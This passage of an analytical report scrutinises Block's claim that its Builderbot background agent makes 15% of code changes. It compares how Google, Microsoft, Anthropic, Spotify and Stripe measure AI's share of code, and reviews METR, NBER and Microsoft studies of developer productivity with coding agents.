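|---|---|---|
| Lines in each Builderbot change | 10 | 400 |
| Lines from Builderbot | 150 | 6,000 |
| Lines from the other 85 changes | 4,250 | 4,250 |
| Builderbot's share of changes | 15% | 15% |
| Builderbot's share of lines | 3% | 59% |

Block would report 15% for both weeks. If Builderbot had submitted the whole migration as one pull request, it would have made one change out of 86, or about 1%, but its share of lines would still have been 59%.

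Counting lines would not measure work any better. The 6,000 lines of the migration might be one simple edit repeated in hundreds of places, while a ten-line correction might have taken two days to find. A good change can also delete more lines than it adds. Merged pull requests have the advantage that a person or an automated process accepted each one into the codebase, whereas an agent can produce any number of lines that nobody ever uses. The count of merges is evidence that Builderbot's output is regularly accepted, but it doesn't measure how much of Block's engineering Builderbot does.

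### What Block has not published

The most useful missing information is the size and type of Builderbot's changes. Many pull requests are routine, such as updating a library, renaming a setting or removing code that no longer runs. Builderbot also handles system configuration, where a change can be just switching one value from "off" to "on". This work is worth automating because it takes up engineers' time and few of them enjoy it. But 1,500 library updates would be a very different achievement from 1,500 new features, and Block's figures are consistent with either or any mixture.

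The period measured matters because migrations come in bursts. Suppose Builderbot makes 1,200 of Block's 9,700 changes in a normal week, or 12.4%. Then the company needs the same edit in 300 services, and Builderbot submits one pull request for each. That week it makes 1,500 of 10,000 changes, or 15%. A single large job could therefore raise the share by as much as several weeks of growth. Block has not said whether its figure is an average over months or comes from one week.

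The 15% figure also excludes rejected work. If reviewers accept only half of Builderbot's pull requests, it has to submit 3,000 a week to merge 1,500. If they accept 90% of everyone else's, the other 8,500 merged changes require about 9,400 pull requests. Builderbot would then make 15% of the merged changes but 24% of those people have to review. A high rejection rate isn't necessarily a serious problem, since an agent's failed attempt may use few resources, but reviewers who read 1,500 bad proposals a week have less time for other work.

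Some merged changes also turn out to be mistakes, and engineers usually undo them with another pull request. Depending on Block's counting rules, a faulty change and its reversal could count as two production code changes, even though together they leave the software as it was. If Builderbot prepared both, its share would go up. The number of Builderbot's changes still in place after a month would be more informative than the number merged.

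Block also has not shown how much people edit Builderbot's work before it merges. The phrase "nearly fully autonomously" suggests they edit very little, but the June announcement described employees redirecting the system as it worked. In the earlier tip example, the change would probably count entirely as Builderbot's, even though it might have been wrong without the Square engineer's warning. Comparing Builderbot's first version of each change with the version Block accepted would show how often people's input alters the result.

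An engineer might start a change and hand it to Builderbot to finish, or take over a branch that Builderbot started. Block could credit the change to whoever opened the pull request, to whoever wrote most of it, or to Builderbot whenever it took part. If shared changes like these are common, the choice of rule could move the 15% figure by several percentage points.

Calculating changes per engineer requires the monthly count of engineers and the rule for who is included, and both are missing. Someone given notice in February might still have been on the payroll in April without writing any code. Excluding such people from the count makes the rate higher. The rate is also higher if Block counts contractors' code but not the contractors themselves.

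Block could disclose all of this without revealing its source code or anything about its customers. It could answer most of these questions with a monthly table of the number of engineers and the numbers of proposed, merged and reversed changes.

### Features shipped

Block has published one measure closer to what its customers receive, the number of features shipped. According to VectorShift, Square shipped 130 features in the first half of 2026, more than three times as many as in the same period of 2025. A feature count is harder to inflate than a pull request count because splitting code into more pieces does not produce more features, and sellers can see whether a promised feature exists.

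The rate works out at five features a week, while Block as a whole makes roughly 10,000 code changes a week. Even if only a third of those changes concerned Square, that would be more than 600 per feature. Most changes must therefore be small parts of a feature, or repairs and maintenance that no seller would notice. Either number could rise a great deal without affecting the other.

The feature count has weaknesses too. Block decides what counts as a feature, so a new button and a new payroll product might each count once. Some of the 130 features may have been nearly finished when the year began, and the half-year includes almost two months before the cuts. The count also doesn't show how much Builderbot contributed. Square could have shipped more because of AI, because managers dropped other projects, or because they broke their plans into smaller releases.

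More features also do not immediately mean more business. Block reported that Square's gross profit grew 13% in the second quarter, up from 9% in the first. The new features may explain part of that improvement, but Block also credited its growing sales force and its partnerships with outside sellers of its products.

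## How the figure compares with those of Spotify, Google, Microsoft and others

Block's 15% is well below the figures from some other companies. Google puts the AI share of its new code at 75%, and Anthropic puts its own at over 80%. Much of the gap may come from the units, since Block's figure is a share of production code changes and the other two are shares of new code.

Most companies measure AI's contribution to their code in one of four ways. Some count the characters or lines that engineers accept from an AI tool. Some report AI's share of all new code, often without explaining how they measured it. Others count the changes that engineers made with AI's help. The narrowest measure, which Block uses for Builderbot, counts only changes that an agent made without a developer guiding each step.

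### Google's rise from 25% to 75%

Most of Google's figures come from its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In October 2024 he said AI generated more than a quarter of all new code, as reported in McKenna's *Over 25% of Google’s code is now written by AI* (2024). Kanchwala's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026) gives around 30% for 2025, and Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives 50% for that autumn. On 22 April 2026 Pichai announced that the share was 75% and added that engineers approve the code. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) still gave the same figure on 21 October.

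Pichai did not define "new code", but Google's engineers have published a formula for one measure of AI's share. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reported in June 2024 that autocomplete supplied 50% of code characters. This percentage is the number of characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions divided by the total they accepted or typed by hand. It seems odd that Pichai gave a figure of little more than 25% four months later.

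The likely explanation is copying and pasting. Programmers constantly move code between files and reuse old passages, and Chandra and Tabachnyk left pasted text out of their total. Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, calculated the share both ways for four weeks in March 2025:

AI share = accepted characters ÷ (accepted + typed + pasted characters)

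AI's share was 28.7% with pastes included in the total and 70.6% without them. These percentages imply that of every 100 characters entering the code, AI supplied about 29, while engineers typed 12 and pasted 59. The formula excludes pastes of 1,000 characters or more and pastes of whole files, so AI's share of everything entered would have been below 28.7%.

If pasting was as common in June 2024 as in March 2025, the 50% for June 2024 would have been about 20% with pastes included, which is much closer to Pichai's October figure. The 28.7% for March 2025 is close to the 30% that Kanchwala gives for that year. Judging from these numbers, Google's earlier public figures probably included pasted text.

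The formula has other limits. It counts a suggestion when the engineer accepts it, so text that the engineer deletes a minute later still adds to AI's share. It also covers only what happens in the code editor, so it would leave out the work of a background agent, which doesn't offer suggestions there.

By 2026 Google was talking mainly about agents. Pichai called the company's way of working "truly agentic" in April, according to Semafor. In February, Computer Weekly reported, Anat Ashkenazi, finance chief of Google's parent company, Alphabet, had told investors that "about 50% of our code is written by coding agents" and then reviewed by engineers. Semafor gives the same percentage for all AI-generated code at Google the previous autumn. Either agents alone now wrote as large a share as all AI tools had then, or Ashkenazi used "coding agents" loosely to mean all AI tools.

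The rise from 25% to 75% could therefore be partly due to a change in what was measured, as well as real growth. The real growth is probably large, since agents became far more capable over those 18 months, but nobody can work out its size from the published percentages.

Google has the data for a better comparison with Block. Its engineers submit their work as "change lists", each a single reviewed change much like a pull request. Tabachnyk and colleagues describe how the company counts these per developer. If Google reported the share of change lists written by agents, that figure would use nearly the same unit as Block's 15%.

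Google may not publish many more percentages of any kind. In October 2026 Pichai said that the AI share of code was no longer relevant and that Google now tracks productivity and quality (Fraga, 2026, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*). This makes sense for a company already at 75%, because the share can't rise much further and managers would learn little from an increase.

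### Microsoft's 20% to 30%

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in April 2025 that AI had written 20% to 30% of the code in some of the company's projects, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Because that range covers only some projects, it isn't a company-wide share. AI could write 30% of the code in a company's three new projects but only 2% in the old ones where most of its engineers work.

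It is also unclear from the statement whether Nadella meant all the code in those projects or only recent additions. A 30% share of all the code would be a much stronger claim. Suppose engineers add 100,000 lines in a year to a project that already has a million. If AI wrote 30,000 of the new lines and none of the old ones, it wrote 30% of the new code but less than 3% of the whole project.

Nadella's figure is now 20 months old. Google's share rose from around 30% to 75% within about a year of his statement, so his figure is a poor guide to what Microsoft's engineers do today. TechSpot also reports that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, expected AI to generate 95% of code within five years. The forecast doesn't specify a unit either.

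### Anthropic, OpenAI and a wider survey

Anthropic defines its figure more carefully than Google or Microsoft do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released an early version of its coding agent, Claude Code.

Anthropic's 80% figure counts lines merged into production. The company's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but that looser figure includes scripts and experimental code, which may never reach a live service. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and because other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines. For example, if Claude wrote 82 of 100 merged lines, an ordinary program generated eight and people wrote ten, then Claude wrote 82% of all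 the lines but 89% (82 ÷ 92) of those written by either Claude or people.

Anthropic's figure includes code that Claude wrote under close supervision. If an engineer directs Claude through six drafts of a change, the lines in the final draft still count as Claude's. This is a reasonable way to count who wrote the code, but it doesn't show how much the AI did on its own, which Block's 15% is meant to measure.

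Some engineers report higher shares for their own work. In January 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their* that leading engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer wrote any of their own code. These reports describe individuals who build AI for a living, and a whole company's share could be much lower.

Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 people who wrote code or managed people who did. According to EconoTimes, they estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. The figure combines code that AI wrote with code it helped with, and respondents may not remember accurately which was which. The tools also changed quickly during 2025, so the average for 2026 is probably higher.

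### Spotify's Honk

Spotify has a background agent called Honk that does much of the same work as Builderbot. It grew out of Fleet Management, an older system that makes one change across hundreds or thousands of software components. Engineers used to write a script for each such job, which works well when every component needs the same edit, such as a new version number. But if a shared library replaces a function that 800 components use in slightly different ways, the script needs a rule for every variation. A language model can instead read each component and adapt the edit.

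Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* explains how the two systems now work together. A tool called Fleetshift finds the components that need a change, schedules the work and tracks the pull requests. Honk, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, edits the code and checks it with test builds. A migration that used to occupy hundreds of teams for weeks or months can now take one engineer a few days. Spotify's latest Java migration across its backend services took three days.

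Engineers can also mention Honk in a Slack conversation and get a pull request back, and a newer version lets several people share a session. Both features resemble Builderbot's. Spotify has found that agents perform measurably worse in its more fragmented codebases, where services don't follow a common pattern. This finding is relevant to Block, which wants one system to work across hundreds of services in different businesses.

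Honk's output has grown quickly. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) put the total at more than 1,500 merged pull requests in November 2025. Anthropic's customer page, *Spotify cuts migration time by 90% with Claude Agent SDK*, puts the rate at more than 650 a month. InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026) reports that two Spotify engineers, Jo Kelly-Fenton and Aleksandar Mitic, told a London conference in March 2026 that Honk had reached 1,000 every ten days. That is about 3,000 a month.

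Spotify has also merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance pull requests over several years, most of them without any human involvement. The great majority came from Fleet Management's scripts, which don't use a language model. If "several years" means five, they averaged about 9,600 a week, which is close to Block's total from every source. A company can therefore automate most of its changes without AI, and the percentage it reports for AI can depend heavily on whether it counts scripted changes in the total. Honk's share of Spotify's changes would be below 7% if the total included those 9,600, even before counting anything that developers wrote, and could be several times higher if it didn't.

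Context Studios' *Spotify Built an AI Coding Agent That Replaced Writing Code* claims that Spotify's senior developers have not coded since December 2025. It is a vendor's blog post, so it is weak evidence for what Spotify's executives said or which developers they meant. Niklas Gustavsson, Spotify's chief architect, was more measured in a talk summarised in Spotify's own article. He said that more than 99% of the company's engineers use AI coding tools every week, and that developers working alongside agents write "the vast majority" of pull requests.

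Both accounts could be accurate if "not coding" means not typing code. A developer can go months without writing a line and still spend that time deciding what an agent should build, correcting its mistakes and checking the result. AI would then write close to 100% of the characters, but the share of changes it makes without a developer's guidance could still be small.

### Stripe's minions

Stripe, which processes online payments for businesses, has the system most like Builderbot. Its background agents, called "minions", build on Block's goose framework, as Builderbot does. According to Stripe's *Minions*, the company made its own copy of goose in late 2024, shortly before Block publicly launched the framework, and adapted the copy to work without supervision.

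Minions produce more than 1,300 merged pull requests a week, up from 1,000 when Stripe first described them. People review all of these pull requests but write none of the code in them. Stripe's definition is clearer than Block's "nearly fully autonomously", because a pull request doesn't count if an engineer rewrites even one line.

According to Stripe, a typical run starts with a Slack message, and the minion then works alone until it has a pull request ready. It uses the same kind of cloud machine as Stripe's engineers, which is available within ten seconds and already contains a recent copy of the code. The minion has no access to customer data or live services from that machine, so Stripe lets it run commands without asking permission.

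At Stripe, ordinary code handles predictable jobs such as checking the style and submitting the change, while the agent handles open-ended ones such as writing the feature or repairing a failed test. Stripe has more than three million tests, and CI runs the relevant ones when the minion submits its work. If a test fails and has no automatic fix, the minion gets one more attempt. After the second CI run, the work goes back to the person who requested it. Stripe sets this limit because each round takes time and money, and further attempts bring diminishing returns.

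Like Block, Stripe keeps notes for agents in particular directories and connects its agents to internal documents and tickets through MCP. The main difference is that Block's employees can redirect Builderbot in the middle of a task, an option Stripe removed from minions. With minions, the Square engineer's warning about tips in the earlier example would have had to be in the original request or come up in review.

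### Companies that sell the tools they describe

Most of these companies have a commercial reason to report a high number. Microsoft sells Copilot through GitHub, and Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents. Google sells its Gemini models to other businesses, and Pichai announced the 75% at an event for its cloud customers. Part of that 75% may come from a competitor's product, since TechSpot reports that some teams at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, use Anthropic's Claude Code.

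Spotify has a less obvious commercial interest. It offers Honk and Fleetshift to other companies as part of a paid product, and its article about them ends by inviting readers to ask its platform team for a walkthrough. It is also a prominent customer of Anthropic, and Gustavsson gave the talk at an Anthropic event. Block now has a similar interest through Builderlab.

Stripe's article ends with an invitation to apply for a job, which gives Stripe a reason to make the work sound impressive, though a weaker one than selling the agents would. These motives don't make the figures false, and a company that misled investors about them could face legal trouble. But a company with several possible percentages to publish will usually choose the one that makes its product look best.

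### One week of work, five percentages

Suppose a company merges 100 changes in a week, each with 100 lines of code. A background agent makes 15 of them alone. Engineers make another 75 with an AI tool in their editor, and the tool writes 3,500 of those 7,500 lines. They make the last 10 without AI.

The company could report that AI made 15% of its changes without step-by-step guidance. It could also report that AI wrote 50% of its new code, because the agent's 1,500 lines and the editor tool's 3,500 add up to half of the 10,000. Or it could report that 90% of its changes involved AI.

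Google's formula for the editor would give two more figures, depending on whether pasted code counts. Suppose that engineers typed 1,500 of their own 5,000 lines that week and pasted the other 3,500, and that all lines are the same length. The 3,500 lines from the editor's AI are then 41% of the total with pastes included (3,500 ÷ 8,500) and 70% without them (3,500 ÷ 5,000). Neither figure includes the background agent's work.

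All five percentages are accurate. If the company changed only the unit it counted, and so published 15% one year and 90% the next, readers would reasonably but wrongly conclude that its use of AI had grown sixfold.

The table sorts the main company claims by unit.

| Unit | Company | Figure | Period or date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters accepted in the editor | Google | 50%, without pastes | June 2024 | Chandra and Tabachnyk |
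| Characters accepted in the editor | Google | 28.7% with pastes, 70.6% without | March 2025 | Tabachnyk and colleagues |
| Share of code, not defined | Microsoft | 20% to 30% in some projects | April 2025 | Satya Nadella, in TechSpot |
| Share of new code, not defined | Google | 75% | April 2026 | Sundar Pichai, in Semafor |
| Share of new code, in merged lines | Anthropic | Over 80% | May 2026 | Anthropic |
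| Changes made with AI's help | Spotify | "The vast majority" | 2026 | Spotify |
| Changes made with AI's help | Block | "Nearly all", including review | June 2026 | Block |
| Changes made without step-by-step guidance | Block | 15%, or about 1,500 a week | April to June 2026 | Block |
| Changes made without step-by-step guidance | Stripe | Over 1,300 a week, no share given | Undated | Stripe |
| Changes made without step-by-step guidance | Spotify | About 700 a week, no share given | March 2026 | Spotify engineers, in InfoQ |

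### Which comparisons with Block are fair

Stripe's minions are the best comparison for Builderbot. Both companies handle payments and count merged pull requests that an agent produced, and both systems started from goose. Block merges about 1,500 of these pull requests a week, and Stripe more than 1,300. The whole difference could come from Block's count, which may include changes that engineers partly rewrote, while Stripe's excludes them.

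Honk's 700 a week is also a fair comparison, although that figure is from March and the rate had recently been rising fast. Many of Honk's changes come from migrations, where one request can produce hundreds of similar pull requests. If Builderbot does more of this work than Stripe's minions do, its higher count would be less impressive.

These comparisons are valid only for weekly counts, not for the share of all changes. Stripe's 1,300 changes a week would be 26% of the total at a company that merged 5,000 a week and 6.5% at one that merged 20,000. Without Stripe's and Spotify's totals, there is no way to tell whether Block's 15% is high or low for a company with a mature background agent.

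Comparing Block's 15% with Google's 75% or Anthropic's 80% is unfair to Block, because the Google and Anthropic figures can include code that an engineer guided closely. The equivalent figure for Block would be the share of its new lines of code that AI tools wrote. Block's "nearly all" is closer to Spotify's "vast majority", though neither makes clear how much of each change the agent wrote.

Block's claim is easier to believe because Stripe and Spotify have also reported background agents that merge hundreds or thousands of changes a week, and one of the two companies started from the same open-source code as Block. Those reports also make Builderbot look less unusual than Block's June announcement implied.

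## What experiments and field data show about output

Weekly counts of merged changes can't show whether engineers finish more work with agents than without them. Measuring that requires comparing engineers who use agents with similar engineers who don't, or with themselves at another time. Block has published no such comparison for Builderbot, so the nearest evidence comes from studies of other tools.

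### METR's 2025 trial

The most reliable comparison is an experiment that decides at random when engineers use AI. Otherwise they might, for example, save AI for easy jobs, which would make it look faster than it is. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran such an experiment between February and June 2025. In it, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they already worked on (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

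Each programmer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each job. The jobs took two hours on average. When they could use AI, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI. The slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but even at 2% the programmers would have misjudged the effect by more than 20 percentage points. This is a reason for caution about Block's "months to days" claim, which also comes from people describing their own speed.

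Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. They also needed little help, having worked on their projects for five years on average, and they knew unwritten rules that the AI did not.

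Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result elsewhere, and wrote that AI might still save a lot of time in small new projects or unfamiliar code. Block's codebase is large and old, like the ones in the trial. But one of Block's main claims is that Builderbot helps engineers change services they have never touched, which the trial did not test.

### The 2026 follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published estimates from more than 800 tasks that February. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out a slowdown, because both intervals include increases in time.

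METR considered these estimates unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks in case they were randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Suppose this programmer has one such task and nine others that take two hours either way. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the programmer submits only the other nine tasks, the trial would show no saving.

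METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to give up their tools. The first trial may have been missing some tasks too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to adjust for the missing tasks and people in the second trial and estimated a 20% speed-up, using assumptions that deliberately lean towards a high figure. METR thought that AI probably helped these programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data could not show how much more.

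Agents also make time harder to measure, because a programmer can do something else while they run. Suppose a job takes two hours by hand, while an agent takes three hours but needs only 30 minutes of the programmer's attention. The job finishes an hour later, but the programmer can handle four such jobs with two hours of attention. Whether AI has slowed the programmer down depends on whether the researcher measures elapsed time or attention. Some of METR's participants said they struggled to report their hours for this reason.

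METR is considering several new study designs, and each has drawbacks. If it randomly assigned each developer to work with or without AI on every task, developers could no longer hold back particular tasks, but the keenest AI users would be even less likely to sign up.

### Other experiments

Experiments with set tasks have usually given more favourable results. Becker and colleagues cite one in which programmers finished 56% faster with AI, but the task was to build a very basic web server, and models are trained on a great deal of similar code. Results from ordinary work are more mixed. Demirer and colleagues cite field experiments in which autocomplete raised output by about 26%, while other randomised studies found no significant change in merged pull requests.

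Fewer experiments have tested agents. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared a coding agent with an AI assistant for chat and code completion, using participants who regularly used that kind of assistant. The agent reduced the effort each task took and helped with some tasks that participants might not have finished without it, but making sure they understood what it was doing remained a problem. *(Im)Paired Programming*, a user study from July 2026, also found that coding agents improved productivity but harmed understanding. If the same happens at Block, an engineer who uses Builderbot on an unfamiliar service may finish the first change quickly but know little more about the service when the next one comes.

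### Three generations of tools

The closest evidence on tools like Builderbot is observational. In May 2026, Demirer and colleagues released their study of more than 100,000 developers as National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper 35275. They combined public GitHub records up to March 2026 with Microsoft's internal data on who used GitHub Copilot. They could also identify many users of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, because both tools leave traces in public projects.

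The researchers could not assign tools to developers, so they matched each developer who adopted one with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier and compared how their output changed. They chose matches from a year earlier because a developer from the same week might have been using AI without leaving a trace. The matched developer also had to be active at the time, because people often try a new tool just before a busy period, and their output would have risen anyway.

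The researchers tested whether the method exaggerated effects by applying it to two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect. Adopting Docker, a program that packages software so it runs the same way on any machine, was followed by a lasting 23% rise in commits. Docker may really help developers, so 23% is a high estimate of how much the method could overstate an effect. The gains from interactive agents are several times larger than 23%.

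The table shows how much each kind of tool added to a developer's weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, as a percentage of what they produced before. The last column counts only the agents' own work.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Background agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
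| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured |

The paper's best-known result, a 180% rise in commits, is roughly the sum of the three figures in the commits row. Those figures are estimates for different groups of people, some of whom adopted autocomplete in 2022 and others agents in 2025, so no single group experienced the full increase.

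On average, background agents opened 72% as many pull requests as the developer had been opening before. This figure isn't directly comparable to Block's 15%, because it is relative to each developer's earlier output and includes pull requests that nobody merged. It is also an average of individual percentages, which gives a lot of weight to developers who used to do very little, since a few extra commits can double their output. Agents' commits came to 105% of previous output among the least active quarter of developers, but only 7% among the most active quarter, who averaged about 20 commits a week. Block's full-time engineers are probably more like the most active quarter.

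### From code to finished software

In every column of the table, code grew much more than projects or releases did. A release is a packaged version of a program that other people can use. With interactive agents, developers changed more than eight times as many lines as before but published only 20% more releases. That 20% depends heavily on Claude Code, whose users published 29% more releases, while the increase was about 1% or less among users of GitHub's interactive agent and of Codex. The margins of error are wide, though, and different kinds of people may have chosen each tool.

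Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of the work combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, such as testing, reviewing and deciding what belongs together. If the earlier stage produces G times as much as before, and people put in the same effort as before, the next stage produces

1 ÷ ∛(0.75 ÷ G³ + 0.25)

times as much. The 0.75 means that a 1% increase from the earlier stage initially adds about 0.75% at the next. The cube comes from the paper's estimate of how easily extra code can replace human effort, an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25. At zero, code and effort would have to come in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers, so 0.25 means that more of one is little use without more of the other.

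Applied repeatedly, the formula predicts that doubling the lines of code would raise the number of files by 43%, commits by 25%, pull requests by 17% and releases by 8%. Unlimited free code would raise releases by only about 9%.

Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised, and they fitted its numbers to autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. Agents did better than the model predicts at several middle stages. Background agents, for instance, increased pull requests far more than commits, presumably because they prepare the whole request. The researchers expect the gap between code and finished software to narrow as tools take over more stages.

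The app stores show a similar gap. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before agents became widespread to about 100,000 in April 2026. New entries also rose in Google's stores for Android apps and Chrome extensions, though less sharply. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow in any of these stores. In Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or people may have no time to discover them.

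These findings apply only loosely to Block. The study excludes software that companies write for their own use. Block also runs live services, so it can put changes into production every day without publishing anything that GitHub would record as a release. The table gives no release figure for background agents because they could not publish releases themselves. The paper gives good reason to expect finished work at Block to grow less than code, but it does not estimate how much less for a tool like Builderbot.

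### Measurements inside companies

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examines a situation closer to Block's. The three researchers work at Microsoft and studied tens of thousands of its engineers after the company made Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI widely available in early 2026. Engineers direct both agents by typing instructions in a command window.

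The study estimated how many pull requests the first adopters would have merged without the tools, based on their past output and that of colleagues who used neither tool. Over almost four months, the adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with a likely range of 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. All of these engineers could already use Copilot in their editors, so the 24% is in addition to any gain from earlier tools.

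Engineers merged 15% more in weeks when they used the tools on three days than in weeks when they didn't use them, and 50% more when they used them on five days or more. Some of this difference could arise because engineers use agents more when they have more code to write. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (2026) followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks and accounted for this by comparing weeks in which the same engineer spent equal time coding. Engineers still completed more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot more, though the extra gain shrank at high levels of use.

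Murphy-Hill and colleagues work for the company behind Copilot CLI and acknowledge that this may have influenced their study. They found that Copilot CLI gave about twice the gain of Claude Code, but this result deserves particular caution because engineers chose their own tools.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports a larger rise at a company that told its developers to double their output. Developers' pull requests rose by about 12% when they began using AI and kept rising with experience. After roughly nine months of use, their rate of pull requests was double what it had been, or 1.5 times under the study's strictest comparison. Longer hours and smaller pull requests did not explain the rise. Because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them, the study can't determine the exact size of AI's effect. Review also fell behind as the number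 of AI-written requests grew.

These gains are large for a company and make a substantial increase at Block believable. Block reported that output per engineer rose 2.5-fold in about three months, a period that included its layoffs. The gains found elsewhere suggest that AI alone would not usually produce so large an increase in that time.

### Merged pull requests across GitHub

If agents help so many individuals produce more code, total output should rise. Demirer and colleagues counted the pull requests merged each month in public GitHub projects from 2019 to early 2026. The count grew steadily until the end of 2024, after which growth accelerated sharply. Growth in new projects also accelerated, but less. By early 2026, Claude Code alone had written or signed more than 5% of public commits. AI's true share must be higher, since many developers submit an agent's work under their own names.

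This growth is strong evidence that agents produce a lot of code that someone accepts, but weak evidence that the code is valuable. Anyone can start a public project, tell an agent to open fifty pull requests and merge them all without reading them. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) mentions earlier research that counted how many agent pull requests people merged with almost no review.

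*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) cites a study in which project maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests from Claude Code. That high acceptance rate doesn't show how substantial the changes were, because a spelling correction counts the same as a major feature.

Programmers can produce more code while working more slowly. In METR's first trial, programmers using AI wrote 47% more lines of code per hour they had expected a task to take, but they took longer to finish. A manager who measured output by lines of code would have seen a large improvement. Similarly, a company can merge twice as many pull requests without its customers noticing any difference.

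### Can faster coding turn months into days?

Writing code takes up only 25% to 35% of the time needed to deliver software, according to Dubach (2026). Suppose a new Square feature takes 60 working days, and writing the code takes 30% of that, or 18 days. If AI doubles the speed of writing, it saves nine days, or 15% of the total. Even if AI made writing instant, it would save only 18 days, or 30%, and the other 42 would remain. Programmers know this limit as Amdahl's law, which says that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take.

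Faster coding alone could not take the feature from "months to days". To deliver it in five days, Block would also have to complete the remaining 42 days of work in five, which is more than eight times as fast.

Agents such as Builderbot now do much of the work besides writing code, including research, testing and review. If a feature takes 60 days, 18 of them spent writing code, then agents that made the writing instant and cut the other 42 days by 80% would reduce the total to 8.4 days. The limit would then be the time people need to decide what the feature should do, try it out and approve its release. If that takes six days, better agents cannot bring the total below six.

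The evidence partly supports this reply. The NBER figures for pull requests suggest that background agents contribute at later stages than autocomplete does. But at the company that set out to double its output, the load on reviewers grew faster than their capacity, so work can pile up at whichever stage still needs people.

Some features could also arrive much sooner without anyone working faster. Our 42 days might include 30 that a Cash App engineer spends waiting for the Square team to make a small change. If Builderbot lets the Cash App engineer make that change, the wait disappears. This could well explain Block's only example, the features that Square's sellers had been waiting for. The sellers would benefit, but this would not mean that each engineer now does ten times as much.

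None of the studies measured how long whole features take to finish. METR's trials can establish whether AI caused a change in working time, but their tasks were too short to show the effect on a three-month project. The NBER and company studies cover months of real work, but they count output per week, and a team can merge more changes every week without finishing any given feature sooner.

Block could test its claim by choosing at random which features in its backlog go to teams using Builderbot, then recording the day each feature reaches customers. Comparing delivery dates from before and after Block introduced Builderbot would be easier but less convincing, because the company also cut staff and may have changed its priorities in the same months.

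### Older results and the models of late 2026

METR's 19% slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The participant who wrote about the trial thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later, and METR's follow-up pointed towards a speed-up. The newer field studies are also becoming dated. The developers in the NBER study adopted their agents by December 2025, and Microsoft's data end in April 2026.

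Demirer and colleagues found evidence that better models increase the gains. Among people who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the increase in commits shrank and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models, then grew sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Early users of Copilot's autocomplete, whose model didn't change during the study period, had no second rise. Models have improved a great deal since Opus 4.5, so the study probably understates how much code today's agents add.

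Surveys can keep up with new models more easily than experiments can. METR (2026) published one in May that asked separately how much AI had increased people's speed and the value of what they produced. METR considers such surveys useful alongside other evidence but flawed, because people find complex numerical questions hard to answer accurately. In METR's first trial, people's estimates were far off.

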